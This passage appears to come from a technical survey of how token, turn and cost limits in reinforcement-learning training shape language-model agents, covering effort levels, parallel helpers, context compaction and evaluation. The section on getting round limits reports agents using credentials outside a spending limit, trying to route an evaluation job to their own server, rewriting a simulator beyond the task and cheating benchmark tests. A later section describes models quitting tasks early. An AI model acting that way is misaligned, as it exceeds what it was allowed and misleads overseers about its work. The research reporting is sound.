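In *ORBIT*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a similar system in the open. They trained a model under a high limit until it stopped improving, then halved the limit and trained again, repeating this until they had four experts. Answers that exceeded the limit earned no reward. They averaged the experts' parameters to get a starting point and distilled all four into one model. The prompts for its four modes describe the budget in words rather than numbers, from "extremely limited" time in the lowest mode to unlimited time in the highest.

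The table shows the result for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Mode | Token limit in training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME tokens | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 81.6% | 20,100 | 74.4% | 4,400 |
| Low | 4K | 59.7% | 3,300 | 71.7% | 1,100 |
| Mid | 8K | 69.5% | 6,600 | 72.8% | 1,900 |
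| High | 16K | 75.0% | 9,600 | 73.5% | 2,800 |
| Xhigh | 32K | 82.6% | 15,500 | 74.5% | 5,400 |

The low mode lost 22 points on the mathematics and less than 3 on the multiple-choice test, so the effect of the same effort setting depends heavily on the kind of work. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the number of deduction steps grew roughly in line with the mode, while the number of steps spent checking and reconsidering grew much faster. That fits the earlier finding that the word "wait" becomes rarer as a limit tightens.

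When Liang, Bai and colleagues trained all four modes together by reinforcement learning, the three higher modes drifted to the same length. They attribute this to truncated attempts dominating the updates and to short answers satisfying every limit at once. A correct answer of 5,000 tokens earns full reward under limits of 8K, 16K and 32K alike. A sharp budget stops a model from using too many tokens, but it rewards using more only through any gain in accuracy, which can be too small to have a noticeable effect on the update.

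Lamb and colleagues trained on all their budgets together, in some cases with equally sharp limits, and their agents did spend more when allowed more steps. This is possibly because their budgets were tight for the work, so a larger allowance often decided whether an agent finished at all. Agents with budgets on calls hardly changed their spending, so the problem may have been present to some degree there too.

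#### A price for each level

DeepSeek trained effort levels together by giving each one its own price per token instead of its own limit. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the system prompt states an effort level b from 1 to 100, and the software adds a length term to the reward:

$$
r_{\text{len}}=-\min\left\{C_{\max},\;k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\},\qquad
k(b)=k_0\,e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}
$$

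Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length, and C_max is the largest possible deduction. The penalty weight k(b) falls exponentially as the effort level rises, and τ sets how quickly. Each group contains attempts at the same task with the same effort level, as in the training by Lamb and colleagues, so the update never compares a low-effort answer with a high-effort one.

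For example, suppose the effort levels in training are 25, 50, 75 and 100, with k₀ = 0.2, L_norm = 10,000 tokens and τ = 25. A 1,000-token plan then lowers the reward by 0.020 at effort 25, 0.007 at 50, 0.003 at 75 and 0.001 at 100. If the model would succeed half the time without the plan, the plan has to raise its success rate to 52% at effort 25 and 50.1% at effort 100 to offset the penalty. The best length now differs between levels even when the same short answer would be right at all of them. The limits in *ORBIT* could not achieve this in joint training.

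The deduction stops growing once it reaches the cap. With C_max = 0.3 and the same numbers, this happens at 15,000 tokens for effort 25. Beyond that length, the model has no further incentive to finish quickly, as it would when nearing a hard limit. The deduction also applies to wrong answers, so it creates the same pressure to give up as other added length penalties, though this pressure weakens as the effort level rises.

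According to DeepSeek's report, raising effort from 25 to 100 used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens and increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. Scores on two agent benchmarks, DeepSWE v1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.1, each rose 8.2 points, to 74.2% and 90.6%. Levels between 60 and 80 achieved most of the gain with less than half the tokens that level 100 used. The last step up to 100 made agents' attempts 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for a marginal improvement. Users can also set values that were not used in training and get outputs of intermediate length. The public interface offers three settings, low, high and max, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100.

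In agent tasks, the effort level controlled how much the model explored and checked over the whole attempt. But the formula counts only reasoning tokens, not tool time, so users who lower the effort level for quicker answers may get a model that thinks less but waits just as long for its tools.

A model trained with effort levels still needs a high enough context limit. The same report found that raising the maximum context in training to one million tokens kept improving results on very long tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0. Even when the penalty per token is low, the model can't do preparation that doesn't fit in the context window.

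## How a model can do more within a limit: batching, delegation and context summaries

A limit applies to one quantity, such as turns or the tokens in the context window. Training under a limit therefore rewards an agent for getting more done per unit of that quantity, and for any action that gives it more units. A discount factor creates only the first incentive. At γ = 0.99 per turn, saving ten turns raises the value of a success by about 11%, but no action can extend the agent's limit, because discounting doesn't impose one.

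Under a limit, adding a turn to the budget helps exactly as much as saving one. In the earlier example with a limit of 100 turns, 75% of successes still fit after 30 turns of setup, and saving or adding ten turns raises that to 91%. A step that does either is therefore itself a setup step, and it is worthwhile if it saves or adds more turns than it uses and the limit might otherwise cut the attempt off. An agent that does no setup has little to gain from such a step, because 99.6% of its successes already fit.

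### Packing more into a turn

The simplest way to save turns is to do several things in one turn. Lamb and colleagues counted how many calls their larger models made per turn to the simulated apps' functions, in attempts that finished within a turn budget. Three models trained with budget-based rewards made about 1.9 calls a turn when the budget was 10 turns, and 1.5 to 1.6 when it was 32. A model trained on task success alone made about one call a turn at every budget.

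All the models saw the same advice to combine calls, so the advice alone can't explain the gap. With a budget of 15, the untrained model averaged 1.45 calls a turn, while the model trained on success alone averaged 1.03. Training on success alone may have discouraged batching because it didn't penalise extra turns, and an agent that makes one call at a time can see each result before choosing the next. The averages count only attempts that finished in time, which overrepresents those that batched. This could exaggerate the rise at tight budgets, but the model trained on success alone stayed at about one call a turn under the same selection.

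Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gets a similar effect from a graded penalty. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the deduction as

$$
C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}
$$

where x is a weighted sum of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the curvature. The cost of one more unit is (1 + kx)^(−q), which falls as the attempt gets longer. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.5, for example, an extra unit costs 71% as much after 10 units as at the start, and 30% as much after 100. A setup step therefore costs least in long attempts, whereas under a limit it costs most there. Cursor reports that penalties of this kind taught the model to make several tool calls in parallel. Parallel calls still count as calls in x, but they save turns.

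Using less of one limited resource doesn't help if another runs out first. *JevSpawn* (2026) ran an agent on puzzle games with limits of 36 to 108 rounds of interaction. In the tile-merging game 2048, its average score with no deadline rose from 315 at 36 rounds to 1,102 at 108. With a 300-second deadline, 85% of the 108-round attempts timed out and scored zero, and the average was 125.

### Splitting the work among helpers

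An agent can save clock time and use fewer of its own turns by giving parts of a task to other agents. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes Agent Swarm, in which a lead agent creates helpers, gives each a subtask and combines their results. The helpers are copies of fixed earlier versions of the model. Training updates only the lead agent and treats the helpers' answers as replies from the environment, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which helper went wrong.

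The reward has three terms:

$$
r = r_{\text{perf}}+\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}
$$

The first term scores the final result. The second rewards the lead agent for creating helpers, because otherwise it tended to end up doing everything itself. The third rewards subtasks that helpers complete, because an agent rewarded only for creating helpers can create dozens without dividing the work sensibly. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

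Kimi Team also changed what the step budget counts. The work proceeds in stages, and each stage costs the lead agent's own steps plus those of the slowest helper:

$$
\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t}\Bigl(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Bigr)
$$

Suppose a task needs five steps of planning, 15 steps on each of six sources, and five steps of writing. One agent would take 100 steps. A lead agent with six helpers would take 5 + 1 + 15 + 5 = 26 critical steps, where the extra 1 is the step that launches the helpers. If one source needed only 5 steps, its helper could spend ten more on setup without adding a critical step, because the other helpers would still be working.

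The training tasks were hard to complete one step at a time within fixed limits on steps and tool calls. Some required searching many independent sources, and others involved long documents or many downloads. The prompts never told the model to use helpers. Kimi Team relied on the limits to make splitting the work the better strategy.

| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research questions) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
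| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Kimi Team's own benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. Much of the BrowseComp gain may come from the extra context rather than the division of labour, because each helper has its own window. A single K2.5 agent that discarded its history when the window filled scored 74.9%. Kimi Team designed its own benchmark around large tasks that suit parallel work, so the gain there may not carry over to other tasks. None of the three comparisons includes a lead agent without this training, so they don't show how much the lead agent learned from the tight budgets.

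A limit on critical steps hardly restricts the total amount of work. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), K2.5 can run up to 100 helpers and 1,500 coordinated steps, and its successor K2.6 up to 300 helpers and 4,000 steps. If 100 helpers shared 1,500 steps equally and worked side by side, they would use only about 15 critical steps. A developer who also wants to control computing costs needs a second limit. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains the coordinating model with a penalty that grows with delay, instead of a cap, and requires accuracy to stay above a minimum.

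### Continuing after the context window fills

Helpers working in parallel multiply the available context. A single agent can extend its own context by replacing old text with a summary, which developers call compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows this way. The model compacts its history each time it nears the context limit, until it has finished the task, and OpenAI has observed it working for more than 24 hours.

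Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, explain how Cursor's model compacts its context by summarizing it. When the text reaches a set length, the software inserts a request for a summary. The model thinks in a scratch space, writes the summary, and continues from it and a short record of its plan and remaining tasks. They compared this with a carefully written summarizing prompt on hard programming tasks, with summaries triggered at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. The trained model's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for the prompt, and halved the error that compaction caused.

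#### From an end point to a recurring cost

Without compaction, an attempt that needs one token more than the window holds fails. With compaction, it continues but loses some detail. Suppose each summary lowers the chance of success by a fraction δ, and the agent can add w tokens between one summary and the next. An attempt of ℓ tokens then has about ℓ/w summaries, and the value of a success is roughly

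$$
V(\ell)\approx(1-\delta)^{\ell/w}=\gamma^{\ell},\qquad \gamma=(1-\delta)^{1/w}
$$

The loss from summaries has the same form as a discount factor. If each summary lowers the expected reward by 5% (δ) and one occurs every 60,000 tokens (w), reading 10,000 tokens of files lowers the expected reward by about 0.9%. The reading is then worthwhile only if it raises a 50% success rate to at least 50.4%. For a single attempt of known length, the value drops once at each summary. Uncertainty about the length smooths these drops into a nearly constant rate of decline.

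An experiment in *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how large δ can be. It varied only the model writing the summaries and kept the model doing the work fixed. With about one summary per attempt, success on SWE-bench ranged from 49.0% with the worst summarizer to 55.5% with the best, so the worst led to about 12% fewer successes. At δ = 12%, the same 10,000 tokens of reading would have to raise the success rate from 50% to 51.1%.

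Most training systems also cap the number of summaries, so there is still a hard token limit, but a larger one. Li and colleagues allowed three summaries, which makes the effective context up to four times the window. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, also allowed three, with a 32,000-token window, and kept limits of 100 or 200 steps per attempt, which summaries do not extend.

Compaction gives an agent a reason to save its preparation in files. Cassano and Rush describe an early version of Composer 2 that worked for 170 turns to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. It had written a small library of C functions because the simulator used non-standard system calls. One summary condensed more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000, but the library was a file on disk, so the summary needed only a few lines to record where it was and what it did. Anything the agent had merely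 read would survive only as far as the summary recorded it.

#### Training the summaries

Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model writes, including the summaries. If an attempt succeeds, training reinforces both the actions and the summaries that preserved the information those actions needed. Cursor doesn't mask attempts that exceed the maximum length, because masking showed no benefit in small tests and the summaries make such attempts rare.

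Li and colleagues tested whether this training is necessary. They used PPO with γ = 1 and rewarded summaries only by whether the task passed or failed. The table shows results for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 200 SWE-bench tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The context window is 80,000 tokens except in the last row.

| Training | Summaries allowed in the test | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
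|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| None | yes | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Attempts end when the window fills | no | 58.3% | 20.2% |
| Attempts end when the window fills | yes | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| Compaction, summaries left out of the update | yes | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Compaction, summaries trained | yes | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| 160,000-token window, no compaction | no | 64.0% | 22.1% |

Training with compaction in an 80,000-token window beat training with a window twice as long and no compaction. Repeated tests typically differed by one to three points, so the Terminal-Bench gap is clearer than some of the smaller gaps. The method has since been used to train GLM-5.2, a larger open model.

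Training an agent with attempts that stop when the context window fills can make it worse at tasks where it may summarize its context and continue. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model, this training raised the SWE-bench score from 47.3% to 52.5% in tests that also stopped when the window filled, but lowered it from 50.5% to 48.2% in tests that allowed summaries. GLM-4.5-Air did not have this problem, so the effect may depend on the model.

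#### Sharing the reward between segments

Each summary rewrites the context, so the training software has to split an attempt into segments. If it averages the loss within each segment and adds up the averages, an attempt with three summaries counts several times as much as one with none. Since failed attempts tend to be longer, the extra weight may also fall mostly on failures and so discourage long attempts. *Glasseek* (2026), which trains web-research agents, corrects the weights. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over all tokens in the batch. Without that step, GLM-4.5-Air's scores fell to 60.0% and 21.3%, about what the model scored before training.

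Early segments are harder to credit because many later actions separate them from the result. Li and colleagues reduce an early segment's credit according to the number of tokens the model writes after it. With their settings, if the formula uses the length of the whole attempt, a segment followed by 45,000 of the attempt's 60,000 generated tokens keeps about 61% of its original credit. The task reward is still undiscounted, but the model learns more slowly from early steps, including setup. Li and colleagues found that this correction raised the SWE-bench score from 63.0% to 66.4%.

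*Traverse* (2026) trains web-search agents and updates the model only on the last segment of each attempt, after the final context summary. This avoids spreading one noisy reward over many segments, but preparation the agent did before that summary gets no direct reinforcement, even when it made the success possible.

Jiang and colleagues add a separate training signal for each summary. The training software compares the probabilities the model gives its next actions after the summary with those it would have given with the original history. The closer they match, the more credit the summary gets. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 4.6 points higher on a web-research benchmark and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench than one trained on the task reward alone, and it made fewer tool calls.

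Agents can also learn when to compact their context. In *AutoCompact* (2026), a coding agent can choose to summarize its context at any time, and its only reward depends on whether the final code passes the tests. The agent then has to judge whether freeing up space justifies losing detail.

### Getting round the limit itself

The incentive to gain budget also applies to methods the developer never intended, and there are documented cases of agents getting round their limits. In *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents had a spending limit for experiments to improve another model. One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, found access credentials that the limit didn't cover and used them to send 15 requests, costing about six cents. A monitoring agent reported it, and the researchers stopped the run and excluded it from their results. In the Doom task, the simulator ran out of memory,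 and the agent rewrote the simulator's memory code, although the task was to produce a program that the simulator could run.

Such cases may be rare. Meng and colleagues report one such run, alongside 41 that they kept. The agent also wasn't being trained under the spending limit at the time, so the case doesn't show that training with budgets causes this behaviour. Attempts at other kinds of shortcut are more common on long tasks. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming jobs, at least one agent tried to cheat the tests on 15 of the 20 audited tasks. These attempts used between 5% and 45% of the tokens of honest work on the same task, so a tight budget could make cheating more attractive.

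If a limit is enforced where the agent can't change it, tampering uses up turns and gains nothing, so we should not expect training to reinforce it. None of the cheating attempts in *SWE-Marathon* earned a reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments that leave a constraint unenforced, and recommends changing the environment in the second case.

A limit holds only if every route around it is closed. Meng and colleagues' authorization service checked the remaining budget before each request and stopped paid work when the money ran out, but the agent's requests never went through that service. In another run, the agent tried to send an evaluation job to its own server, which would record the incoming requests. The researchers had cut off public network access, so the network rules blocked the attempt.

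## Checking what a limit taught the model

The formulas for limits and penalties describe what training rewards, but the model can learn something different, because it may ignore a stated limit or carry a habit from one kind of task to another. After a training run, a developer can test the model by measuring its success at several limits, comparing its early decisions with its late ones, and watching what it does as a limit approaches. The developer can also offer it optional setup steps whose value is known in advance.

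### Success at several limits

The simplest test runs the trained model and the model it started from on the same tasks, at a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the training limit. Zhu, Jin and colleagues did this in November 2026 for *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four interactive benchmarks:

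- FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid of ice without falling through a hole;
- DeepCoder-MT, in which it submits a program, sees the test results and revises it;
- BFCL-v3, which tests calls to software tools;
- InterCode-SQL, which tests database queries.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Each figure is the share of tasks the model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

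| Benchmark | Full limit (turns) | Quarter limit, before training | Quarter limit, after | Full limit, before training | Full limit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| BFCL-v3 | 24 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

At the full limit, training added between 7 and 20 points. The trained model was still ahead of the original at half the limit, but at a quarter it did worse on all four benchmarks, by 11 points on the coding one. The smaller model showed much the same pattern.

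Tasks that become impossible under a tight limit can't explain the reversal. Each turn in DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL is a complete submission, so an agent could in principle solve every task in one turn. For the other two benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues estimated the largest share of tasks that any agent could solve within each limit, and both models scored well below that.

The scoring rule could account for part of the reversal. If each of eight independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds 57% of the time. If training makes the eight attempts nearly identical, that figure falls towards 10%, even though each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. A developer should therefore also report the success rate of single attempts, which is what most users experience.

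The same data can show whether a model adjusts to a limit. Suppose 30% of attempts succeed within 25 turns when the prompt states a limit of 100. If the prompt then states a limit of 25 and the success rate is still about 30%, the model is working at its usual pace and the limit is cutting off the slow attempts. A rate of 45% would mean the model changed its approach.

### Early and late decisions

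You can't tell from a success rate which part of an attempt training improved. To find out, Zhu and colleagues saved intermediate points from many attempts, half by the original 4-billion-parameter model and half by the trained one. They had each model choose the next action 16 times from every saved point and compared the average quality of the choices.

Single actions could be scored reliably on two benchmarks. In FrozenLake, a program worked backwards from the goal to calculate each move's value given the number of turns left. In DeepCoder-MT, the score was the share of tests the submitted program passed.

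The trained model chose better than the original model in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the coding states, but after an error it chose better in 65.7% and 67.3%, respectively. From those error states, it completed the task 51.3% of the time in FrozenLake, against 38.6% for the original model, and 38.5% of the time in coding, against 22.9%. It had little or no advantage near the start of attempts and a larger one later on.

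On the coding benchmark, the average reward for a whole attempt gradually rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of single actions, measured on a fixed set of 512 states, gradually fell by 0.097.

#### Why free turns would have this effect

Under a fixed limit, a wrong first submission doesn't reduce the agent's reward if the agent fixes it in time. Zhu and colleagues write that the usual objective "does not explicitly distinguish solutions that require different amounts of interaction", as long as they finish within the budget.

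A simple example shows how the limit determines which skill is worth improving. Suppose an agent's first program is correct 40% of the time, and each later repair has a 30% chance of fixing an incorrect program.

| Skill | Success within 10 turns | Success within 2 turns |
|---|---|---|
| First try 40%, repair 30% | 97.6% | 58% |
| First try improves to 50% | 98.0% | 65% |
| Repair improves to 35% | 98.8% | 61% |

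With ten turns, a small improvement in repair raises the reward three times as much as a larger improvement in the first try. With two turns, the improvement in the first try raises the reward more than twice as much as the improvement in repair. Training only at ten turns therefore favors getting better at repair, and the resulting model will look weak when a user allows two turns.

#### Other explanations

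Both ways of scoring actions could make the trained model's early choices look worse than they were. The FrozenLake calculation applies a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a detour that adds two moves lowers a move's value by about 10%. GRPO training had no discount and did not penalize detours. Some of the moves scored as worse may therefore have been slower but no less likely to reach the goal. That fits the idea that extra turns carried no penalty, but it isn't a loss of skill.

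In the coding benchmark, a model may submit a program mainly to find out which tests fail. Such a program scores badly but may still help the next attempt. If the trained model learned to use early turns this way, its lower scores on those turns would partly reflect preparation. Reading a sample of first submissions would help distinguish preparation from weaker attempts to solve the problem.

The error states were also partly artificial. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In the coding benchmark, they had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, alter the program until it passed fewer tests. They call both proxies. A smaller check on BFCL used 191 real attempts that contained a failed tool call. The trained model corrected 41.4% of these errors on its next action, compared with 27.2% for the original model.

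GiGPO, another training method, compares attempts that pass through the same state and gives each action its own credit, discounted by 0.95 per step. On FrozenLake at a quarter of the limit, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% with GiGPO, 28.7% with GRPO and 30.3% before training. PPO reached 38.5%, and the researchers list no such discount for it. More accurate credit for single actions is therefore probably enough to explain the gain, even if the discount did not teach the model to be quick.

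GiGPO didn't help on the coding benchmark. At a quarter of the limit, the model scored 28.8% after GiGPO, compared with 34.0% before training. GiGPO gives step credit only when attempts reach exactly the same state, which rarely happens in coding, so its discount had almost no effect.

Training two copies of a model under the same limit, one with a small reward deduction per turn, could settle much of this. If the quality of early actions falls only in the copy without the deduction, the missing deduction is the likely cause.

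### Training on a mixture of limits

Zhu and colleagues tried to fix the weakness at tight limits with BudgetMix, a method that draws each task's limit at random from ten values, spaced at intervals of 10% of the full limit. For a benchmark with 10 turns these are 1 to 10, and for one with 24 turns they are 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 20, 22 and 24. All 16 attempts in a group share a limit. As in the runs with a fixed limit, the prompt includes the number of turns left, and an attempt that runs out of turns earns zero.

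Each attempt still has a hard turn limit, but over the whole run, working quickly earns the reward more often. On a 10-turn benchmark with limits from one to ten turns, a solution that takes three turns earns the reward under eight of the ten limits, while one that takes eight turns earns it under only three. A model that adapts to the stated limit can work slowly when the limit is loose without losing reward, but a model that works at the same pace whatever the prompt states loses the reward under more of the limits with each extra turn it takes, as it would if the limit were random and hidden.

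Compared with training at the full limit only, BudgetMix raised scores by 7.5 points at a quarter of the limit, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. These are averages over the four benchmarks, both model sizes and three training methods (GRPO, GiGPO and PPO). At the full limit, BudgetMix scored about one point higher. With GRPO and the larger model, it raised the coding score at a quarter of the limit from 31.5% to 45.5%, while the original model scored 42.8%. The quality of single actions held steady or improved slightly during BudgetMix training.

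The pattern of gains fits the explanation that extra turns carry no penalty until the limit, since training with tighter turn limits improved early actions. Practice could also explain the gains, because the model trained at the full limit had never seen a prompt that allowed only two or three turns, while the BudgetMix model had trained on many. Testing both models at the full limit, where the prompt is familiar to both, and scoring how quickly they finish would help separate the two explanations. If the BudgetMix model still finishes sooner, training has changed its general pace.

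The full-limit result is weak evidence that training on tight limits didn't teach the model to skip slow but useful preparation everywhere, since that would probably have lowered its score at the full limit. But these benchmarks are short, and three of them allow at most 24 turns, so preparation may not affect scores much.

### Testing above the training limit

A developer should also test a model with more time than it had in training. Kimi Team report that models trained under rigid token budgets often fall back on the short reasoning that training rewarded, even when they are later given more tokens for a hard problem. Kimi Team call this length overfitting.

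This habit is easy to miss if a developer measures success only up to the training limit, because the model can look efficient. Above the limit, its success curve is flat, while the curve of the model it started from may keep rising. The other sign is that its answers stay about as long as the old budget allowed, even when it is failing.

Kimi Team's remedy, called Toggle, alternates between a phase with a budget and a phase without one. Let r be the ordinary reward for an answer y to a problem x, and let r̄ be the average reward of the group. The phases switch every m updates, and the reward is

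$$
\tilde r=\begin{cases} r\cdot\mathbb{1}\bigl[\bar r<\lambda\ \text{ or }\ |y|\le \text{budget}(x)\bigr] & \text{budgeted phase}\\ r & \text{free phase}\end{cases}
$$

The software sets each problem's budget once, at the start of training, from the lengths of the model's correct answers. In the budgeted phase, an answer over budget earns nothing, but only if the model's average on that problem already reaches the threshold λ. In the free phase, an answer can run to the maximum length without penalty.

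Suppose λ is 0.5 and a problem's budget is 6,000 tokens. In a group of eight answers, six are right, three of them within the budget. The average reward is 0.75, so the budget applies. Only the three short correct answers now earn reward, and the group average falls to 0.375. Each short correct answer gets a weight of +0.625 and each long correct one −0.375. In the free phase, all six correct answers get +0.25. Each long correct answer's weights over the two phases add up to −0.125, so training on this problem still favours brevity.

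If only three of the eight answers were right, the average would be 0.375, which is below the threshold, so the budget would not apply. A long correct answer would then get +0.625 in both phases. Toggle therefore penalizes long answers on problems that the model usually solves but not on harder ones, much as LASER-D's separate targets do.

Kimi Team tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model. Outputs became 25% to 30% shorter on average, with a negligible effect on scores. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. When they trained only on mathematics and programming, answers to science and general-knowledge questions also got shorter, with slightly lower scores.

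Those figures show that the budgeted phase saved tokens with little loss in performance. They are weaker evidence that the free phase cured length overfitting, because testing that would require comparing the model with one trained under the budget throughout, with both given a much higher token allowance at test time. The shorter science answers are also consistent with the MATH500 result under truncation, where the model seemed to shorten even answers that already fit within the limit.

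### Behaviour near the limit

Hurrying makes sense as a sharp limit approaches, but a model may hurry too early or in response to a limit that will not stop it.

The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tracks how much of its context window remains. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had to rebuild its product for the model. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, attributes this to the model summarising aggressively as the end of its window approached and writing its thoughts and observations to files. According to fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, Cognition saw it take shortcuts and finish tasks prematurely when it seemed to be near the end of its window. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving very precise but wrong figures. Part of the fix was to turn on a test version with a one-million-token window.

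Anthropic, which makes the model, found the same behaviour while building software for long programming jobs, and calls it "context anxiety". With Sonnet 4.5, summarising the old text was not enough to stop it, so the engineers cleared the window completely and started a fresh agent with notes from the last one. The problem had largely disappeared in the next model they used, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes it as gone, and the resets as "dead weight".

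#### Why a model might stop early

Training under a hard limit could produce this habit of stopping early. If an overrun earns zero reward, an agent may do better to submit at once than to run a last check, and it should stop earlier the less accurately it can tell how much room remains. In a product that summarises the context and lets the agent continue, the agent cannot overrun, so stopping early only loses the benefit of the check. Anthropic has not said whether it trained Sonnet 4.5 this way, so this is only a possible cause.

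Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Lost in Context* that models misjudge how many tokens a task will need. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with up to 12 disks. Every problem fitted comfortably within the models' token limits. A panel of language models read each attempt and flagged statements that the task was too long to complete.

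Some models often said they were giving up. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 73.4% of its failures and DeepSeek-R1 in 66.3%, but Sonnet 4.5 in only 10.7%. When models made such statements, they overestimated their token use by about 24% on average, and otherwise they underestimated it by 19%. After controlling for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in attempts with such statements, and correct answers were about 54% longer.

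The researchers asked for each estimate after the model had finished, so giving up may have caused the high estimates rather than the other way around. The low figure for Sonnet 4.5 doesn't contradict Cognition's experience, because a puzzle that takes one answer tests whether a model refuses a long task at the start, while Devin's users saw a model hurrying at the end of a long session.

Training can weaken this habit. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to imitate correct solutions that contained no statements of concern about length. On five-disk puzzles, which were not in the training examples, the rate of these statements fell from 28% to 12% and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. Training on all correct solutions, including those with such statements, lowered accuracy to 46.7%. Rewarding only the right answer would likewise reinforce these statements in any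 successful attempt that contained them.

#### What later models do

The behaviour has become rarer in Anthropic's models but has not disappeared. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to hand over, or trims its own work, most often when the software shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. It recommends not showing the count or, if that isn't possible, telling the model that it has ample room. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its current models, still recommends telling Claude when the software will summarise its context, because otherwise Claude may try to finish as the limit approaches.

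This seems to conflict with BudgetMix, which shows the agent a countdown and gets better results. But BudgetMix's countdown is accurate, because the attempt ends at zero. In a product that summarises old text, work can continue after the window fills, so a countdown gives the agent a deadline that doesn't exist.

Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, tested four newer models on 90 questions that required searching a large set of documents about US government finances. They let the models replace parts of their own history with summaries, showed them how full the window was, and warned them when it was nearly full. With a 64,000-token window, Claude Opus 5.5 usually answered and stopped after the first warning, although it could have summarised and continued, as the other models mostly did. Except with a large window, Opus 5.5 also scored lower than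 it did under the usual arrangement, in which the software triggers the summaries.

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro waited to summarise when told to consider it only once the window was 85% full. With a 128,000-token window, K3's median first summary came at 84% full with that instruction and 29% without it. With a 256,000-token window, the figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro were 83% and 40%. At windows of 128,000 tokens or more, both models scored about 8 points below the ordinary arrangement without the instruction, or roughly seven questions out of 90.

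Devoto and colleagues conjecture that penalties for long attempts in K3's training may have taught it to save tokens even when it had room. Their own results give a reason for caution, because Opus 5.5 also summarised early without the instruction, at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token window, with no noticeable change in accuracy. Nobody outside the companies knows how all four models were trained, so the test can't link any training rule to any habit.

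A sharp limit gives a model no reason to save tokens while most of the window is free, so a habit of summarising when 16% or 29% of the window is used looks more like a response to a cost that starts with the first token. The habit could also come from training with a smaller window.

A developer can separate these by keeping the real window fixed and changing only the number shown to the model. For example, they could run the same tasks with a 200,000-token window and tell the model that it holds 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000 tokens, or give no figure. If the model finishes or summarises at the same share of the stated window each time, it is responding to the stated limit. If it does so after the same number of tokens each time, it has learned a fixed length. If it does worse late in the attempt whatever the prompt states, the length of the text is probably the problem.

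### Offering setup steps of known value

None of these tests measures how much effort a model will spend on preparation. The experiments by Devoto and colleagues come close, because they varied the window and a summary takes effort now but helps later. However, the value of each summary depended on the task, so an early one could have been wise or wasteful. A cleaner experiment would fix the value of a setup step in advance, vary the limit, and count how often the model takes the step.

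Suppose an agent has a routine job that takes exactly 40 turns and succeeds half the time. Before starting, the agent may use 20 turns on a calibration that raises its chance of success by g percentage points. The environment determines success by a random draw, so the benefit of calibration is known exactly, and the prompt states it. The experimenter repeats the offer with g set to 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 and with limits of 50, 70, 100 and 200 turns.

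The table shows the smallest gain an agent should act on under each of three costs of time, if it has learned that cost perfectly. In each case the attempt ends at the limit.

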